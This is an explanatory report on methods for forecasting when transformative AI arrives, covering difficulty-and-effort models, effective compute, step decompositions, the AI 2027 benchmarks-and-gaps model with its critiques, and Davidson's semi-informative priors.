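# Estimating how hard AI milestones are and how much effort goes into them, to forecast when transformative AI arrives

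## What difficulty and effort mean in an AI forecast

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The AI Futures Project's post *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces one branch of it to Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Some forecasters survey experts or run prediction markets. Others build explicit models. In many of these models, reaching the target takes a certain amount of work, people do that work at a certain rate, and the target is reached when they have done all the work required.

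Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is a well-known example. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, projected how much developers could afford each year, and looked for the year when they could afford enough. The middle estimate was around 2050.

In this report, a milestone is a defined level of AI capability whose arrival date someone wants to forecast. A step is one of the separate achievements that a milestone may require, such as building an AI that keeps learning while it works. Effort is what goes into development: researchers, money, computation and, increasingly, work by AI systems. Difficulty is the total effort needed to reach a step or milestone, and it must be stated as an amount with a unit, such as a million researcher-years.

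### Difficulty as an unknown threshold

*How to Treat Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources, D, that people must spend to solve it. It supposes that they have none of the solution until they have spent D, and then have all of it.

This model is too simple. Researchers get lucky or unlucky, and some get more done in a year than others. Cotton-Barratt expected these complications to make little difference to the results. The assumption that success is all-or-nothing is less realistic, since AI systems tend to acquire an ability gradually, and Cotton-Barratt conceded to a reader that binary success is not always a good model. Forecasters get around this problem by defining a milestone as a test that a system either passes or fails.

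The main problem is that nobody knows D. Giving a laptop to every child is hard, but its cost is fairly easy to estimate because the job repeats a known task many times. People need to work out how to build a profitable fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence only once, and there is no good class of similar projects to compare either with. Nobody knows D for these projects even to the nearest factor of ten.

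What a forecaster can do is spread belief over the possible values of D, so much chance to each range, with the chances adding up to 100%. That is a probability distribution over difficulty. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep ignorance is that no tenfold range, from X to 10X, deserves more than a 30% chance. The simplest distribution of this kind gives every doubling of effort the same chance of success between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of having succeeded by the time effort reaches z is then

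log(z / x) / log(y / x)

Suppose the difficulty lies somewhere between a thousand and a billion researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold ranges that make up that span. The chance of success within 100,000 researcher-years is then one in three, because that much effort covers two of the six ranges. If researchers have not succeeded by then, the four remaining ranges share all the probability, so the next tenfold increase in effort has a 25% chance of working, up from about 17% at the outset.

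The formula assumes the problem is solvable, so a forecaster who doubts this should multiply the result by the chance that it is. It also ignores what people can observe about the current state of the problem. Nobody thinks another $100 will solve fusion today, whatever probability the formula gives.

### Compute and effective compute

Researcher-years are one possible unit. Cotra and many later forecasters count computation instead, which people in the field call compute and measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications. For a sense of scale, the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. (Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks trends in the field.)

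Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. Unlike raw compute, it accounts for programmers continually finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If better algorithms let a developer match last year's performance with a third of the computation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP in last year's terms.

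The two factors, training compute and software, improve at different speeds, and the rate for compute is much better known. Training compute has been growing about 4.5-fold a year, according to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. The same survey puts software gains at 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year on general text prediction and knowledge tests and more than tenfold in mathematics and coding, with an overall best guess of 6.3-fold. Multiplying 4.5 by 6.3 gives growth in effective compute of about 28-fold a year. Davidson and Houlden use about tenfold in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. The difference between these two estimates matters less than it seems to, as the next formula shows.

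Effective compute also has a conceptual weakness. It measures how much more computation the old methods would need to match the new ones. If a new method does something the old ones could not do at any scale, that amount is infinite and the unit stops being useful.

### Turning difficulty into years

Let D be the difficulty, E the effort so far in the same unit, and g the factor by which accumulated effort multiplies each year. After t years the total is E × g^t. Setting that equal to D and solving for t gives

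years to go = ln(D / E) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the milestone turns out to be ten times harder than the forecaster thought. The extra wait is ln(10) / ln(g) years. This depends only on g, not on D or E, so the delay is the same whether the milestone had looked two years away or forty. The delay is about 1.7 years if accumulated effort grows fourfold a year, and about 22 years if it grows by 11% a year.

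| Yearly growth of accumulated effort | Delay if 10 times harder | Delay if 100 times harder | Delay if 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 22 years | 44 years | 66 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| Fourfold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

This is why forecasters talk in orders of magnitude. Each further factor of ten in difficulty adds the same delay, so they need to get the number of factors of ten roughly right, and an error of 30% or even a factor of two hardly matters when effort is growing fast. It is also why they use estimates as vague as Cotra's for the compute required. In its review of timeline models, Epoch AI reports that these range from 10^24 to 10^52 FLOP. The upper figure is 10^28 times the lower, an absurd ratio, but effort growing fourfold a year would cover it in about 47 years, if anyone could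 keep up such growth for so long. At 11% a year, it would take more than six centuries.

The same arithmetic makes the growth rate of effort as important as difficulty. A milestone that needs a thousand times the effort so far is five years away if effort grows fourfold a year, and ten years away if it grows twofold. At fourfold growth, the milestone would have to be another thousand times harder to cause the same delay. The disagreement over the growth of effective compute is mild by comparison, since a tenfold increase takes a year at tenfold annual growth and about eight months at 28-fold.

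The delay is even longer if growth stops altogether. After effort has quadrupled every year for several years, the accumulated total is only about a third more than the latest year's effort. If yearly effort then levels off, the total takes twelve years to grow tenfold, instead of the 1.7 years it would take with continued growth.

Yearly effort and accumulated effort grow at about the same rate only after a long period of steady growth, so using one in place of the other as E after a sudden change gives wrong dates. Models that count training compute usually estimate how large a single training run must be, in which case E is the largest run so far, not the sum of all runs. The formula works with either definition of E, provided D and E measure the same thing.

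### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had put a closely related idea into one line in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wanted to know how quickly a machine of about human ability would turn into something far beyond it, and wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort applied to improving the system, by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, collects Bostrom's examples. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns. Organizations are highly recalcitrant, since a vast amount of effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. The recalcitrance of AI software is hard to judge, and could be very low if only one last insight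 were missing.

The difficulty of reaching a higher level of intelligence is the total effort it takes to get there from the current level. If recalcitrance stays constant at R, the difficulty is R times the increase in intelligence. If recalcitrance changes as the system improves, the difficulty is the integral of R with respect to intelligence from the current level to the higher one.

Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends heavily on how recalcitrance (R) changes as the system improves. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, assumes that optimization power rises linearly with intelligence, as it would if the system worked on itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, which is the book's "explosion". If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no explosion. Benthall argues that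 recalcitrance might well rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one.

Benthall also claims that Bostrom does not mention this possibility, but that claim is unfair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom's warning that recalcitrance would not stay constant near the physical limits of information processing, and notes that he meant the equations "for illustration only".

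Benthall's other, stronger complaint is that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. A member of the reading group similarly worried that saying optimization power will increase is not much use without some idea of how far, since effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without anything dramatic following. The threshold version avoids part of this problem because it needs only a unit for effort and a test for the milestone, not a scale of intelligence.

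### The milestones that people forecast

The test causes a lot of confusion because forecasters aim at quite different targets and sometimes give them the same name.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities rather than its effect on society. It is roughly AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, but the details vary between authors. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats AGI as a family of concepts. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Another definition requires the versatility of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, and GPT-5 scored 57% on that scale.

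The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using "AGI" as a technical term and instead forecasts narrower milestones, three of which come up often.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. To qualify in the group's model, ACs working alone and using at most 5% of the project's compute must keep the project moving as fast as human coders would without any AI.

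A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also takes over the rest of AI research. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This requires what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. By definition, a SAR must also qualify as an AC, so it is at least as hard to build.

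Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, including AI research. The test is whether it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Any use of "AGI" in the group's charts refers to TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

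These milestones differ in difficulty, so the formula gives them different dates even when everyone agrees about effort. Transformative AI adds a further delay, because a capability can exist in one company's data center long before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, though they doubt that software would take as long. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

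The wording of a survey question alone can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Some of that gap may reflect the time it takes to put machines to work. But a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so extra difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the remaining gap.

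The definition of a milestone can also change while its name stays the same. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario that the same group published in April 2025, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The group set the thresholds at 30 times the speed and 30 times as many copies. By December 2025 it had dropped the speed and cost requirements, and a SAR now only has to match the project's best researchers. SAR dates from early 2025 therefore refer to a harder milestone than the current definition describes.

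Comparing forecasts made at different times causes the same problem. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland and Halstead had changed their minds between the two posts, chiefly because of new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. A reader who combined the two sets of dates could wrongly conclude that they expected the SAR before the AC that it has to include.

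## Splitting the path to a milestone into steps

The threshold model treats a milestone as a single piece of work. Many forecasters prefer to split it into parts, because they have opinions about the parts, such as how soon robots will be cheap or when AI will cope with a very large codebase, but little idea about the whole. Their lists of parts vary a lot. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* describes how AGI could be divided into jobs to automate (driving, teaching, consulting), abilities (vision, language, planning, social skills), or technical prerequisites such as good memory and learning from few examples. Some lists also include things that must not happen, such as a war over Taiwan.

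Adding a required step can never bring a milestone closer and usually delays it. The length of the delay depends on whether people can work on the steps at the same time and whether their difficulties are correlated.

### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose a milestone needs three steps. Researchers have the same chance of completing a step in any given year, however long they have been at it, and the average wait is ten years. The chance of completing one such step within t years is

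1 − e^(−t/10)

which comes to 63% for ten years. If people work on all three steps at once, and luck with one has no bearing on the others, the chance of having all three is the cube of that figure, or 25%. If work on each step can begin only when the previous one is complete, the chance is

1 − e^(−t/10) × (1 + t/10 + (t/10)²/2)

or 8% for ten years.

| Years of work | One step | Three steps in parallel | Three steps in sequence |
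|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| 20 | 86% | 65% | 32% |
| 30 | 95% | 86% | 58% |

The average wait is ten years for one step, about 18 years for three steps in parallel and 30 years for three in sequence. Three parallel steps take longer than one because the milestone is reached only when the slowest step is finished.

These are the chances at the outset, and they change a lot once work is under way. If a forecaster knows that researchers have completed two of the three sequential steps, the chance of reaching the milestone in the next ten years is back to 63%. A forecaster who knows only that 30 years have passed without the milestone should give the next ten years 44% if the steps are sequential and 62% if they are parallel, so having three parallel steps rather than one now makes almost no difference.

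Davidson got a similar result with a more elaborate model, which treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with an unknown chance of producing AGI. If the chance assigned to success in the first year (the first-trial probability) is 1 in 300, and there is no AGI by 2020, a single-step model gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Two parallel steps raise that to 5.4%, and a hundred steps raise it to 6.9%.

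More steps make AGI more likely by 2036 because Davidson held the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of effort fixed across the models. Extra steps therefore shift probability from the early years, when nobody could have completed them all, to the later years. The effect is stronger in the sequential version. With ten steps, its yearly chance of success overtakes that of the single-step model only after about 50 years.

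The result also depends on Davidson's minimal assumption that at least one step was incomplete in 2020. If the forecaster thinks that several were incomplete, the estimated chance of AGI falls. It can also fall if the forecaster holds fixed a low chance of success over 500 years instead of 100, which amounts to believing that AGI is extremely hard and has many separate parts. So a long list of steps doesn't justify a late date unless the forecaster also has a view about how many remain.

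All these calculations assume that the steps are independent, which Davidson admits is fairly unrealistic. A forecaster might face ten parallel steps and think it equally likely that AI research is easy, with each step taking five years on average, or hard, with each taking fifteen. The same case applies to all ten steps. Each step then has a 68% chance of being completed within ten years. Multiplying the ten chances together gives a 2% chance of completing them all in that time, but the correct figure is 12%, nearly all of it from the easy case.

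The mistake is using 68% for every step. If researchers complete nine of the steps within ten years, research is almost certainly easy, and the chance for the last step is 86%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding.

### Counting insights

The Median Group, a research organization, compiled a list of major past technical insights in AI, with details of who discovered them, and put it into an interactive model. The user guesses what share of all the necessary insights people have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

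An insight here is an advance in understanding that lets AI do more without extra resources. The Median Group deliberately left out growth in computing power. It argued that computation is expensive and finite, and that allocating it well will not keep AI improving without new ideas.

A simplified version shows how such a model behaves. If insights arrive at a steady rate, and people found a share p of them in n years, the remaining wait is

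n × (1 − p) / p

If we count from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of the field, n is 70 years. If people have found 90% of the insights, the wait is eight years. At 50% it is 70 years, and at 10% it is 630. If the total stock of insights instead grows by 11% a year, the growth formula from the previous section gives waits of one, seven and 22 years.

A forecaster can use the history to estimate how fast insights have been arriving, but not to estimate p, and the forecast depends mostly on p. It is also not obvious what counts as one insight, or whether a new network architecture should count the same as a modest improvement to a training method.

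A more serious problem is that separate steps can merge as systems get bigger. A list from 2015 might well have had separate entries for translation, summarizing, answering questions and writing code. Large language models learned all four from much the same training. A forecaster who assumed that each needed its own discovery would have been much too pessimistic, though defenders of the insights approach can fairly answer that the architecture behind those models was itself an insight.

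### Ten conditions for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to multiply the probabilities of a list of conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale.

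| Condition | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
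| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, although none of the entries looks absurd and half are at least 70%. Ten steps at 58% each would give the same result. The steps would have to average 79% to reach 10%, and 92% to match the most optimistic judge's estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

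The lowest entry, 16% for running costs, is also the most disputed. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to become at most 100 times more cost-efficient in 15 years, so AI software would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation. They put an 80% probability on AI needing between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to their 16%.

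Other estimates of the brain's computation are far lower. Davidson uses Joe Carlsmith's median of 10^15 operations per second, which is at least five orders of magnitude lower. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project criticized the higher estimate for a different reason. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), he recalls finding that the median computation required to run the AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's, and thinking it "way off".

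Using Carlsmith's figure in the same rough calculation raises the 16% to about 74%, but the final answer rises from 0.4% to only 1.8%. Also raising the entry for chips and power to 90%, since more efficient AI would need less of both, brings it to 3.6%. Someone who thinks 0.4% is far too low therefore has to disagree with much of the list, or with how its entries are combined.

One way to do that is to argue that the conditions are more closely connected than the table allows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities already take this into account. They assume, for instance, that a world on course for transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also assume that war and regulation would be more likely in such a world, because governments would see their power under threat.

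That is the right method, but it requires difficult judgments. Few people have reliable intuitions about chip production in a world that already has human-level algorithms, rapid learning, cheap operation and good robots. Forecasters can easily start from today's world and adjust too little.

Another objection is that the list leaves out some routes. AI that could automate research but couldn't control a robot might design the robots or find the faster learning methods. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they chose conditions general enough to cover any likely route. They also doubt that AI will rapidly improve hardware, because its energy efficiency is nearing the limits set by semiconductor physics. That argument is reasonable for chips but weaker for robots and learning methods. Their estimate is also so low that even an unlikely route they missed can outweigh it. If such a route has a 5% chance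 of working, the total rises from 0.4% to 5.4%.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the title might suggest. They think AGI is likely eventually, and their conclusion would still hold if superhuman AI arrived before 2043 but was expensive or uneven.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

Multiplying chances gives the probability of success by one fixed date. The AI 2027 team wanted a range of dates, so it added up delays instead. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) calls this method "benchmarks and gaps". Its target is a superhuman coder, a more demanding predecessor of the group's Automated Coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

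The starting point is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Lifland and Jurkovic call it saturated when AI reaches an average score of 1.5, about what they think the best human would get with eight hours per task. At the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6. They then list what an AI that saturated RE-Bench would still lack, as a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last. The table gives the median size of each gap in months, with an 80% range in brackets. The FutureSearch column combines the views of two professional forecasters from a company of that name.

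| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialization | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
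| Everything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. To cross this gap, an AI must complete software projects of roughly a month with 80% reliability, given clear instructions and automatic tests. Lifland estimates that the horizon will be about 2.5 hours when RE-Bench saturates and must reach two to four working weeks. That is around five doublings, at about three months each. This gap has the most data behind it, but the estimated time to cross it still ranges from two months to twelve years.

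The engineering complexity step is the move from files totaling 20,000 lines of code to a codebase of more than 500,000. Lifland treats this as two more doublings of the time horizon, or six months, then halves the result because nothing else about the task is getting harder.

To cross the feedback gap, the AI has to work from a vague description with no tests to check itself against. Jurkovic found that AI performance on METR's messier tasks lagged behind performance on tidy ones by 7 months for tasks over an hour and 15 months for shorter ones. Jurkovic expected the skills from earlier gaps to carry over, and so estimated that crossing this gap would take much less time than either lag. Lifland got a range by multiplying three rough guesses, using the AI model o3-mini for the arithmetic.

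Parallel projects are several codebases that have to work together. Specialization means doing the exact work of a leading AI company. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that both gaps are small because they think an AI that has reached this point will already have most of the skills. For each gap, they count only the work that the earlier ones leave undone, which also accounts for steps that earlier progress makes unnecessary.

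The "cost and speed" gap covers the 30-fold requirements. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this gap from falling prices. Epoch AI had found that the cost of a given level of performance was falling by a median of 50-fold a year, at which rate a 30-fold cut would take about ten months. The last gap is an allowance for anything the forecasters overlooked.

The medians add up to 42.5 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. If one gap proves large, the others probably will too, so the simulation draws their sizes with a correlation of 0.7. With perfect correlation, if one of Lifland's low estimates came true, they all would, for a total of six months. The same would apply to the high estimates, which total almost 25 years. If the gaps were independent, large ones would partly offset small ones.

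All these estimates in months assume the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that AI speeds up the work along the way. Software research goes 5% to 60% faster when RE-Bench saturates, and the median speedup is 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) once the superhuman coder arrives. The half of AI progress that comes from more computing power does not speed up. With Lifland's medians, the 42.5 months take about 22 calendar months.

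In April 2025 the method gave median dates of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% range ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. A month later Lifland revised the model, which moved the median to March 2030. Almost all the changes concerned the pace of the work, especially diminishing returns to research, not the size of the gaps.

### titotal's critique

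In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of these forecasts. It focused mainly on a simpler method that the same team had used alongside the one based on gaps. The simpler method projects the growth of time horizons forward until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last.

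titotal pointed out that this curve becomes infinite on a date that has nothing to do with the AI's current ability. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The answer is the same whether the AI starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen nanoseconds. The team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI is.

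They also defended the curve's general shape. An AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Long tasks also repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on them may come faster. These are decent reasons to expect a speed-up at some point, but they give little indication of when it would start. Lifland conceded that the team's thinking had been underdeveloped.

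The dispute matters less for the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which needs only about five doublings. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the total falls from 15 months to about 12. This is a clear advantage of the method, though Lifland gave it more weight for other reasons.

titotal had complaints about the gaps method too. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores and got a saturation date in 2026, but the simulation did not use it. It used ranges that each forecaster chose by judgment, and Lifland's stretched to January 2031. Lifland defended adjusting a trend by judgment, but accepted that the RE-Bench stage perhaps did not belong in the model. titotal also objected that the gaps are guesses about technology that does not exist yet, and that nobody can check them. Lifland and Jurkovic had already said that no existing benchmark could settle when AI crosses each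 gap, although someone might build one.

The most concrete problem titotal found was an error in how the model increased the AI speed-up over time. Run backward, the model implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without AI. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it had software research running at 3.06 times its normal speed, instead of the 1.87 Lifland intended. Correcting the error made the time-horizon method's median nine months later. The correction also lengthens Lifland's gaps from 22 calendar months to about 26, using medians alone.

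With other corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid titotal $500 but still maintained that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

That is a fair defense of building models, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the dates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model, and its median date for full automation of coding became roughly three to five years later than it had been in April. The team attributes this more to changes in its modeling than to new evidence about AI.

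### Are breakthroughs still missing?

Some people think the important steps are few and that nobody knows how to take them. The usual candidates are continual learning (keeping what one learns on the job), data efficiency (learning from as few examples as a person needs) and reliability. If these people are right, extending current trends is the wrong way to forecast. The chance of a breakthrough might be roughly constant from year to year, and the three-step table at the start of this section would be a better guide than the trends.

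*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a mild version of this view in its slow scenario. In that scenario, the simple scaling of data and model size that drove progress from 2018 to 2023 comes to an end, but progress does not stop completely. The essay presents this as the slowest timeline with a good argument behind it, barring catastrophes and deliberate pauses.

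Reliability is the weakest of the three candidates, because it has improved along with everything else. METR found that an AI's time horizon is about five times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Between 2019 and 2025 the 80% horizon doubled every 7.5 months, almost as fast as the 50% horizon. At that rate, closing a fivefold gap takes about a year and a half. Much stricter standards could take longer to meet. An AI that makes a hundred decisions in a row, any of which can ruin the job, must get each one right 99.8% of the time to succeed in 80% of attempts. It can make more mistakes if it notices and fixes them.

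Data efficiency matters more for some milestones than for others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave fast learning only a 40% chance because many human skills come from years of trial and error in which each attempt depends on the last. Developers can make up for slow learning by having thousands of copies of an AI practice at once. That works well for code, where a computer can check the attempts, and less well for jobs where feedback is slow or comes from the physical world. Poor data efficiency could therefore delay transformative AI for years without delaying an Automated Coder.

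Forecasters disagree most about continual learning. The FutureSearch forecasters argued that AI would need memory to keep track of what dozens of colleagues want as their goals change, which was one reason they estimated the feedback gap at 18 months. Jurkovic thought a little extra training on a company's own work would be enough for specialization, and allowed less than two weeks.

The evidence from 2026 favors Jurkovic's side, at least for AI research. Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward in November mainly because of evidence that AI was speeding up such research. Either this research does not need the missing abilities, or existing methods supply enough of them. Faster research should also shorten the search for any breakthrough still needed.

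But AI that speeds up research can still rely on people who remember last month's failed experiments and know what the company is trying to do. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to manage without them, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to do the same in nearly every field. Even the November forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI leaves a substantial chance that something necessary is missing.

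A forecaster can include that possibility without deciding whether it is true. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that one breakthrough is missing, with an average wait of ten years, should assign a probability of about 11% to a delay of more than a decade.

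## Estimating difficulty from past effort and from biology

Forecasters need a good idea of what AI systems are missing to make a good list of the remaining steps. Around 2020, AI systems were so far from AGI that few people had much idea, so two researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to forecast AGI without such a list. Tom Davidson looked at how long ambitious research usually takes and how much work on AI had already been done without producing AGI. Ajeya Cotra looked at how much computation it took for human intelligence to arise in nature. Their dates are now mostly of historical interest, but their methods are still the obvious ones for a problem that nobody is close to solving.

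### Laplace's rule

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and got a short yearly update on how many people were working on AI, how much computation they were using and whether they had built AGI yet. Davidson asked what chance this person should have given, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson's definition of AGI also required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

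The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar question. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it rose on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same chance of rising every day, and that this chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The answer is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

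For AGI, each year is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After n failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) for success in the next year. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 20%.

But the same rule, applied in 1956, gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and people at the Dartmouth workshop could have known that. Because the rule's estimates were much too high in 1956, they are still too high after 64 years without AGI. Its early predictions also depend on the length of each trial. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

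### Choosing a first-trial probability

Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial. This is the first-trial probability, which the previous section used in passing. A value of 1/X is like starting with X imaginary trials, of which one succeeded. Davidson calls that one a virtual success. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is 1 / (X + n). To get the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials, multiply the chances of failing on each and subtract the product from 1. Almost everything cancels, which leaves

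m / (X − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central value for X was 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, that gives 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the same formula with X = 2, which gives 16 / 81, or 20%.

Under the formula, there is a 50% chance of success within the first X − 1 trials, so someone who chose 1/300 in 1956 was giving AGI a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within three centuries.

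To choose X, Davidson compared AGI with four groups of other achievements.

| Comparison | First-trial probability it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | About 1/300; 1/50 if optimistic |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or too many would be due at once |
| Past technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
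| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considered the top row the most relevant. Its estimate is based on 11 successful projects that took a median of 75 years, and he lowered it because a list of successes leaves out the failures. The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant to AI. He considered all four arguments weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three either way. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

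### How much the past failures count

The formula gives little support to the common argument that AGI won't arrive soon because people have been trying since the 1950s without success. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the chance of success in a 16-year period is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64 years of failure. At 1/300, it falls from 5.1% to 4.2%. The drop is large only if quick success was likely to begin with, as under Laplace's rule, where the chance falls from 94% to 20%. So anyone who gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 was relying on a belief that AGI is extremely hard, and would have needed that belief in 1956 too.

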